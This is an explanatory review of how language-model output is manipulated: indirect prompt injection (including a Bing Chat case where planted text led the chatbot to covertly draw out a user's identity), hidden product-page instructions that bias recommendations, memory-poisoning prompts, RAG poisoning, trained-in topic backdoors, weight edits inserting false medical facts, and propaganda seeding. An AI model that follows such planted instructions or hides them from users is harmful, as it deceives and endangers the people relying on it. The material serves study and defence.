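# Manipulating language models into producing malicious code or misleading content

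## How a language model's output can be steered, and by whom

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and programming tools on these models, and many people now act on their output. Output manipulation means causing a model to produce content that serves an attacker and that the model's user or developer did not want. The content may be a false answer, a program with a security hole, or a command that other software runs immediately. An attacker can do this by tampering with the text a model learns from, altering the model itself, planting text where the model will read it, or exploiting names that models tend to make up.

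### One channel for instructions and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random, weighted by probability, then adds it to the end and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred of these steps. The probabilities depend only on the text so far and the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training (also called weights). The text before the answer is called the context, and a program called the harness assembles it from sources such as instructions, files, web pages and tool results.

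Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, a product that uses a language model to suggest or write code, to finish a half-written file. The context may then hold the vendor's standing instructions, the programmer's request, the file, two other files open in the editor, and some documentation for a library that a stranger wrote. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, give this situation a compact notation. D is what the developer wrote: the prompt, the instructions and the developer's own code. U is the untrusted context, which covers imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, code from other people's libraries, and the output of other tools or models. The model's output is a sample from

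π(· | D ∪ U)

Here π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs, the bar means "given", and ∪ joins D and U into one input. This joining causes the problem, because the union does not record who wrote which passage. A system that took D and U as separate inputs could, in principle, follow one and use the other only for reference. If the programmer types "use the old login function", and a stranger has left the same sentence in a comment in a downloaded file, the model receives the same tokens for both.

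In practice, harnesses wrap passages in role tags that label them as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely on them surprisingly little. They wrapped identical web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure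 was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the model's internal representation of the role depended mostly on how the text was written and hardly at all on its tag. This was one conversation on one model, but the probe's readings also tracked the success of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it showed the most.

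Earlier work had suggested the same. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for distinguishing instructions from data. Neither careful prompting nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of the problem to the first step of processing, where an ordinary model turns a word into the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. It proposes rotating the numbers for data so that the two differ from the start.

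### A database query, with and without a placeholder

Programmers have met a problem of this shape before, and solved it. Websites keep their records in databases, and many databases take their orders in a language called SQL. Imagine a shop whose site looks up a customer's orders by name. A careless programmer builds the query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
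```

If Ada types her name into the name box on a shop's website, the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ada'`, which means "show every order whose customer is Ada". If Mr O'Brien types his, the database receives `customer = 'O'Brien'`, treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of his name as more of the query, and returns an error. An attacker can follow the apostrophe with valid SQL, such as an extra condition that is true of every order in the shop, and the site then displays everybody's orders. This attack, in which text typed into the name box becomes part of the command, is called SQL injection.

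The careful programmer writes a placeholder instead:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
```

The database first receives the query with a question mark in place of the name, and works out the query's structure. It receives the name separately, as a value to put where the question mark stands. The query's meaning is already fixed by then, so the database treats an apostrophe in the name as an ordinary character. A search for Mr O'Brien returns his orders. If an attacker enters text meant to change the query, the database looks for a customer with that text as a name and finds none.

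SQL injection is a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, so an attacker may want a model to write code that contains it. (It is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness.) It is also the usual analogy for what goes wrong in a model's context. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls this flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection.

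*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy between the two attacks is dangerous. It accepts that they have a similar cause but argues that they cannot be fixed in the same way. A database treats instructions and data differently, so placeholders in a query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token, so a prompt has no equivalent of a placeholder. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and that designers should regard a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider may always be able to trick it into misusing. This seems right for ordinary models, but it may not always be true, since designs like *ASIDE* try to build the distinction between instructions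 and data into the model.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction against the wishes of its user or operator. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. The term dates from 2022, and at first people pictured a direct attack, with a user telling a chatbot to disregard the company's instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined what happens when someone other than the user prompts the model. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that arrive inside material the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. Without accessing the recruiter's system, one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

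Much of the 2023 work used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in parts of a page that visitors do not see, and the model followed them. One set of instructions told it to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. The tester, playing the user, asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about plans for the day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they published under a pen name. The planted text had stated only the aim, not these steps. Bing Chat also blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a page.

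A comment inside a software package could also influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, once a programmer had the package open. The effect was fragile, and much weaker inside larger applications. All of these demonstrations established that an attacker could reach a user through material the user was reading. They were done on products that have since changed, and they don't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

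### When the user is the attacker, and when the user is the victim

A user can attack the restrictions that a model's maker has set, for example by coaxing the model into writing ransomware. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak, and NIST classes the aim as enabling misuse. The user gets the output they wanted, and other people are harmed by it.

A third party can also steer a model against its user, so that someone who asks for a login page receives one with a security flaw. NIST calls this an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one and exploits users' trust in it. Most of what follows concerns users in this position.

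The distinction affects what a defence has to look for. A request for ransomware is plainly malicious, so developers can train a model to refuse it, but a request for a login page is innocent. Munir and colleagues add that insecure code looks like any other code, so the output contains no forbidden content to trigger a refusal either. The distinction is less clear when a customer persuades a company's agent to run database queries of the customer's choosing, because the customer is both a user and an attacker, and the victim is the operator.

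### Points of entry

The attacker's options depend on what the attacker can get hold of.

| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the text or code that a developer gathers for training | After the model trains on it |
| Weights | A copy of the model's parameters, and some way to get others to use the altered copy | Whenever someone runs that copy |
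| Context | A passage that the model will read, such as a web page, an email, a code comment or a tool's output | While the model is answering |
| Invented names | A name that models tend to make up, registered in a public catalogue of software packages | When a person or an agent installs the package |

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to steer a model's output. An attacker can do this without breaking into a system. According to NIST, publishers of training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change their content. An attacker can also tamper with a model's weights and offer the altered version to others. This is easiest when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain it. Either method can install a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour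 that appears only when the input contains a particular feature.

Planting text in the context requires the least of the attacker. Greshake and colleagues observed that it takes less skill and money than attacks on training, and almost no knowledge of the model. Slopsquatting does not even require the model to read anything from the attacker. The attacker registers a package name that the model has invented, so the package exists when the model recommends it.

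### Completion, chat and agents

Programming tools have changed so much since 2021 that the same planted sentence could have quite different consequences today. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) divide the history of these tools into three generations in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*.

Completion tools came first, from about 2020 to 2022. The original GitHub Copilot used the code around the cursor to suggest a continuation, which the programmer could accept or ignore. Maloyan and Namiot write that attackers could then only poison the training data and manipulate the output. This probably understates the exposure, because U was not empty even then. Completion engines already collected snippets from recently opened files, and the 2023 test on Copilot relied on this.

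Chat assistants followed between 2022 and 2024. A programmer could describe a problem, paste in an error message or part of a forum post, and get a whole function back. Pasting added text written by someone else to the model's context, though the programmer had at least chosen that text.

Since 2024 the leading tools have been coding agents, which can edit files, run commands and use other tools on their own. Examples are Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and now Copilot. An agent works in a loop: the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back into the context for the next step. U therefore grows as the work goes on, taking in web pages, project files and program output that no one selected and perhaps no one ever sees. The payload, which is the harmful output or action the attack aims at, can now be a command that has already run, instead of a bad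 line of code from a completion tool that a programmer might still notice.

### What the rates measure

Research on these attacks mostly reports one of two figures. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs in which a stated detector finds a vulnerability. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, as the study defines it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier findings that about 40% of programs from GitHub Copilot were vulnerable, as were at least 62% of a large set of C programs from nine models and at least 11% of PHP websites from GPT-4. The tasks and the means of finding flaws differed, so we can't conclude from these figures that GPT-4 was the safest of these systems or that PHP is a safe language.

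The choice of detection method alone can greatly change how much vulnerable code a study finds. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that, on one set of Copilot's code, CodeQL found the weakness under study in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. CodeQL is a static analyser, which checks code against a set of rules without running it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran security tests on working programs from three models. On one benchmark, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the programs failed, and two static analysers had flagged only 4.2–5.6% of those failures.

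A static analyser can closely match human reviewers on the share of code that is secure while disagreeing with them about many individual samples. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 generated samples by hand and judged 61% of them secure. The analyser Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its verdicts matched the human ones. The totals were close because Semgrep passed about as many insecure samples as it wrongly flagged secure ones. Experts can also disagree with each other. Two engineers who labelled 50 programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on 33.

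A vulnerability rate reported without the share of programs that work can make a repair method look successful when it has broken the programs. Lunghi and colleagues tried a method that feeds an analyser's warnings back to the model. On one benchmark of web applications, it cut the share that attackers could exploit to zero for two of the models. It also cut the share that worked to zero, because the models had followed a warning about network settings and made the applications unreachable.

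Attack success rates have a further weakness, which is the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaking methods by Huang and colleagues, who had reported 89% success for their own and 31% for its rival. The rival got one response per goal. The new method got 392, and counted as successful if the response that a scoring model picked out as the best of them succeeded. Chance does a great deal of work under such rules. If a single try has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

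1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so a method that nearly always fails can score 98%.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or another model, also distort measured attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If its errors lean towards false alarms on one system and missed successes on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Comparing systems within a single study, with the same tasks, tries and judge, avoids many of these problems, but evidently not this one, since the same judge can err differently on each system.

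A rate may also cover only one step of an attack. Munir and colleagues measured how often models write vulnerable code when an insecure instruction is in the context, but they put the instruction there themselves. A real attacker has to get the text into someone else's context, and then needs the programmer to accept the code and ship it. Munir and colleagues also counted any weakness of medium severity or above, whether or not the instruction asked for it.

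## Steering answers, summaries and recommendations towards falsehood

An attacker may need only a few false words in a chatbot's answer to deceive a reader. For example, the chatbot might recommend a rival's product instead of the best one, or answer "yes" instead of "no". The harm occurs when the reader believes the false answer.

### Planted documents

Many chatbots look things up before they answer. In this arrangement, known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, a program called the retriever picks a few texts from a large store, and the model answers with those texts in its context. The store may hold a company's files, a copy of Wikipedia or pages from the open web. The retriever converts the question Q and every text T into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which come out similar when two texts deal with the same subject. It then computes a score for each text:

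score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f and g are the converters for questions and texts, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The k texts with the highest scores go into the context. The score measures how closely a text matches the question, regardless of who wrote the text or whether it is true.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who can add a few texts to the store but cannot read the rest of it or query the model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance. A planted text must score high enough to be among the k texts the retriever picks (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the false answer when the model is given no other text (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question would score very highly but contain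 no answer.

Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. One part resembles the question, most simply by reusing its wording. The other, written by GPT-4, states the false answer in plausible prose. For the question of who runs OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short report falsely claiming that Tim Cook had left Apple to take the job. The model answers from the documents it receives, as its operator intended. Because the text contains no instructions, the attack is not prompt injection, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it.

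The main experiment used 100 factual questions and a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers planted five texts for each question and set the retriever to return five passages per question. Before the attack, Google's PaLM 2 answered 70% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them. Across eight models and three sets of questions, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. These rates came from an automated check for the false answer in the output. When people checked the same outputs, the rates were similar, though GPT-4's fell from 97% to 92%.

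Zou and colleagues also planted each part by itself, and separately an instruction telling the model what to answer:

| Planted text | Attacker's share of the five retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question's wording and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

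The 2.7 million genuine passages offered less protection than their number suggests, because an average of 4.8 of the five texts given to the model (96%) came from the attacker. The attack succeeded less often when the retriever picked more than five texts, which let genuine passages in. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. An attacker should therefore do best with questions that few other people have written about.

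Some changes to the system weakened the attack without stopping it. Rewording each question before the search, so that it no longer matched the planted wording, cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Self-RAG and CRAG, two systems that assess the retrieved texts before using them, still gave the false answer 73–87% of the time. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the planted texts being relevant, since relevance is much of what these systems check. A simple agent that ran its own searches gave the false answer to 52–72% of questions, depending on the question set.

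All of these models date from 2023, and the researchers put the texts in the store themselves. They did not test whether an attacker could do this, but they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which makes it plausible.

### Product recommendations and an assistant's memory

Sellers can manipulate AI search tools through their own websites, which the tools already read, without breaking into anyone's store of documents. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) describes preference manipulation attacks, in which text on a product's page makes a model favour that product over its competitors. The experiments used commercial AI search engines. In one experiment, the search engine recommended both of two cameras when neither page contained an attack, but recommended the other camera less often once one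 page did. The attack also worked for invented products, which the model could not have known about from training.

For search, a direct instruction to recommend only the attacker's product worked best. The attacker could also tell the model not to mention the instruction, so the shopper saw what looked like an ordinary recommendation. The same technique worked on plugins, the add-on tools a model can choose between. Models were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulative description as a comparable competitor.

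If one seller puts such text on its product page, competitors have a reason to follow, but as more of them do, all the products lose visibility in the results. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by cheating whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had. It suggests that sellers' self-restraint won't be enough to keep such text off product pages.

By 2026, ordinary businesses were trying a version of this whose effects could last beyond a single search. Many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies placing instructions to alter this memory behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.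 If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the click.

Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do more harm than one for a product such as a camera. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers advertise as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

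These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how often an assistant saved the request or changed a later recommendation because of it. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Still, the request arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that reliably distinguished its user from a web page would have reason to obey it.

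### A sanctioned source in search answers

Some companies specialise in getting their clients' material into AI answers, which they call generative engine optimisation. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 such companies and argues that states could use the same methods to get propaganda into chatbots' answers. This is different from using chatbots to write propaganda, which propagandists also do.

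Miller and two colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French. They gave the prompts to one model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and collected 3,000 answers.

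Of these, 16.6% served the propaganda, either by endorsing the claim or by treating it as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the reader that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for one of the claims, that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products.

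The foundation's material reached the answers through 437 different links on sites that repeat one another. Miller calls this synthetic laundering because it makes one source look like many. If quantity matters as much on the open web as it did in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, such copying could be quite effective. But the Demos figures don't show whether the copies changed any answers.

The blog post *Haversack of RAG*, by flyingpenguin, accepts that a chatbot asked leading questions about invented stories will answer as if they were true about one time in six. It disputes the conclusion that Russia set up the sites to influence AI models. Miller's evidence for this purpose includes an audit finding that 98% of the foundation's pages let AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, extract unlimited text. That is weak evidence of intent, because many ordinary websites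 are just as open. The founder's record and the copying between sites make deliberate propaganda very likely, but they don't show that it was aimed at AI models.

The choice of models also matters. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model in the study, and had offered it only to developers and never in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. The 16.6% is therefore a poor guide to what users of these companies' main chatbots would have read.

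### Opinions and facts that a model learns

An operator can block a website from search results in minutes, but removing information from a model's weights is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) argues that the only remedy is to retrain the model. DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) shows how an attacker can use training data to change how a model writes about one topic. The attacker chooses an instruction, such as to write negatively about the topic, and adds training examples in which questions on that topic receive the answers the instruction would have produced. After training, the model responds as if the instruction were in its prompt whenever the topic comes up. The topic itself triggers the backdoor, so an innocent user sets it off by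 asking about it.

Abortion was the hardest topic to shift, with the share of negative answers rising from 10% to 32%, and OpenAI was the easiest. The poisoned training changed the model's tone more than putting the instruction openly in its prompt, because the model followed such prompts imperfectly. A filter that scans the context for planted instructions would find none. Fact-checking may not help much either, since an answer can be slanted without containing a false statement.

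A false medical claim can in principle be checked, but it can also injure someone who acts on it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that altering just 1.1% of a model's weights can insert incorrect biomedical facts, and confirmed this with 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the errors but still performed as well on other biomedical tasks, so a hospital that gave it a general medical exam would probably not detect them.

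The attacker still has to get someone to use the altered copy. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, notes that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared, because training is expensive. It also notes that most of these models learned from public text, such as web pages, so an attacker can corrupt a model through its training text before anyone shares it. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also covers attacks through the prompt, and warns that jailbreaks have worked even on commercial models with many safeguards.

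In these experiments the researchers controlled the training or the weights. DFRLab instead looked for signs that a model had been trained on real propaganda. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and then tested the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The base version continues text and has not been trained as a chat assistant. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

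Common Crawl archived one article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, at least 17 times during 2023. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. But the archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, and the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, load their text with a script that the archive's crawler does not run, so the archive saved them without their text.

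A page can therefore be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in the model. Reciting an article also doesn't prove that a chatbot would endorse it, because a base model continues whatever text it receives, true or false. The RT result shows that the article survived Meta's filtering and that the model memorised it, but not what a chat assistant built on that model would say about the laboratories.

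### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about such propaganda concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filtered these sites out of its training data, says the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. But The Decoder reported that one of the sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

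NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* adds that they debunked the stories in 48% of cases and gave no real answer in 18%.

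Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered another explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure claims found on Pravda sites. They ran four separate sessions per chatbot in each of two cities and collected 416 answers.

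Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support a falsehood. Fourteen of the 34 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the team's own prompts on obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots that search the web cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so the search finds little else.

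The choice of prompts does not explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. The five NewsGuard prompts that Alyukov and colleagues reused account for 160 of their 416 answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those prompts, the rate for them would have been 13%. The rest of the gap must come from factors such as the choice of chatbots, the rules for counting, and the NewsGuard prompts that were not reused. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, but Alyukov and colleagues published enough for others to check their work, so their figure is more dependable for the chatbots they tested.

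Their explanation does not rule out grooming. They reasoned that if grooming worked, Pravda citations would appear in response to all kinds of prompts, not just obscure ones. But the *PoisonedRAG* experiments suggest that planted text is most effective when little other text competes with it, so even a successful campaign would show up first in data voids. Lawfare similarly argues that propagandists can exploit a void by spreading a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up.

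Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids. They doubt that this one does, because Pravda translates everything from its sources whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a fair argument about the network's intentions, but a site that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them.

Other tests from around this time also found few Pravda citations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) put questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributable to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. Such sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. In a more recent test by the German broadcaster NDR, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava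 pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, chatbots cited Pravda for two questions out of 30.

These tests mostly measure what a chatbot finds by searching, so they cannot show whether models have learned Pravda's claims in training. DFRLab could not determine this either. It found that the number of articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl had grown from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, but Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its output. DFRLab still expects the material to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is too confident, given that it found no trace of the nearly 10,000 archived pages from Reliable Russian News.

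### Tests on models of 2026

The laboratory figures for *PoisonedRAG* and Virtual Prompt Injection come from 2023 models. Researchers have tested newer models mainly on propaganda, where the problem persists. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of the free version of Claude in April 2026. When the auditors asked about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as ordinary users would, Claude repeated the falsehood in three answers out of 20, citing RT or Pravda sites. In seven earlier audits, it had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts.

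Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase. But with 20 prompts, three failures are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, so the audit shows that the failure still happens but gives little evidence about the trend. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that news coverage exposing the Pravda sites could push them up the search rankings, because many search engines rank a page partly by how many others link to it.

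The Global Disinformation Index deliberately looked for data voids, in this case topics that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on these topics. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers.

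These rates apply only to voids, not to ordinary questions about the news. But an attacker can easily create a void by inventing an event, because the attacker will be the only source on it until someone notices and publishes a denial. In one of GDI's examples, pro-Kremlin sites reported that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, the capture had not happened, so mainstream outlets had not covered it.

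GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times. Some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and some reported no evidence for it. A reader who asks only once cannot tell that the next answer might be the opposite.

GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that the claims were also reaching the model from sites that were not on the list.

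## Why manipulated code can do more harm than manipulated text

Manipulated code can do harm without anyone believing it, because a computer carries out whatever instructions a program contains, whereas a false report that a village has fallen does harm only if someone believes it. Munir and colleagues argue that manipulated code is harder to intercept and has worse consequences than a wrong answer or an unwanted action, because it leaves a lasting weakness in the victim's software. However, some of the usual reasons for singling out code also apply to text, and developers can check code in ways that readers cannot check prose.

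### What a program is allowed to do

A program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. On a developer's computer, these may include access to source code, saved passwords and the keys to a company's servers, so one harmful line can reach all of them. A coding agent may run that line before anyone reads it.

A flawed program on a server can also give a stranger its permissions. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a login check written by a model steered towards secure code. The program unpacks a token from the visitor's browser with a standard Python tool for stored objects, without checking where the token came from. That tool also runs commands hidden in the object, so a visitor could run any code on the server with the server's permissions.

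The damage a flaw can do depends on who can reach it and what the program is allowed to access, which is often hard to tell from the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, searched open-source software for flaws. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. Of eight published flaws that the model rated critical, only one kept that rating after outside scoring and the maintainers' assessments.

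Manipulated code can do severe harm because it runs, although many flaws do little. Text can be worse in a particular case. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer could kill someone, which most website bugs could not do. But a person has to act on the dose, and that person or a pharmacist has a chance to notice the error.

### How far a flaw spreads and how long it lasts

Developers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A flaw in one package enters every program that includes it and reaches those programs' users, most of whom have never heard of the package. Munir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single popular package can reach more than 100,000 dependents. False text can spread widely too, but a planted document can affect only the people who ask the right question.

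Software flaws can remain unfixed after they are found. In the Mythos search, the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms examined 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had gone into the projects' code by 22 May 2026. Some maintainers may have had little time to respond by then. Help Net Security also reports on a survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders by Echo, a software supply-chain company. When asked about the biggest barrier to better supply-chain security, 37% said they detect more vulnerabilities than they can fix.

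Propaganda in a model's weights is also hard to remove, as the dispute over the Pravda network showed, but retraining the model improves its future answers. Retraining doesn't fix code the model has already written, which stays in thousands of separate projects until someone finds and replaces it in each.

### Code that works and is still insecure

A functional test gives a program an input and compares the result with what the developer expected. The carelessly written shop website described earlier, which pastes a customer's name into a database query, would pass such a test for Ada, because it returns her orders, and for every other customer whose name has no apostrophe. The flaw appears only when someone types an input that the developer didn't think of and so couldn't have written a test for.

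Most of the working programs that Lunghi and colleagues tested on one benchmark were insecure. Tessa and colleagues call security a worst-case property, meaning that a program that behaves well on average is still insecure if one input lets an attacker in.

Code can also be secure but useless, like the web applications that became unreachable after a model followed an analyser's warning. Tessa and colleagues cite results for SVEN, a method of steering models towards secure code. SVEN scored 71.91% on security alone, but 29.14% when a program also had to work at the first attempt.

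False text can also pass a superficial check, because a fluent answer looks the same whether or not it is true. But when code passes its tests, developers have a specific reason to trust it, and many teams release software on that basis.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Models sometimes write insecure code even when nobody is attacking them, and estimates of how often vary widely. The well-known figure of about 40% for GitHub Copilot comes from a 2022 test by Pearce and colleagues, which used tasks where security mattered. Munir and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models ordinary coding tasks with no malicious instructions and found weaknesses of medium or higher severity in only 1.7–5.1% of the results.

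These figures don't show an improvement, because the tasks and detectors differed. The models in the 2026 study were also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so its rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. Lunghi and colleagues found high failure rates in the same year, but in programs built to test security. A current baseline is therefore a few per cent for small models on ordinary tasks, but it can exceed half on tasks with many opportunities for a security mistake.

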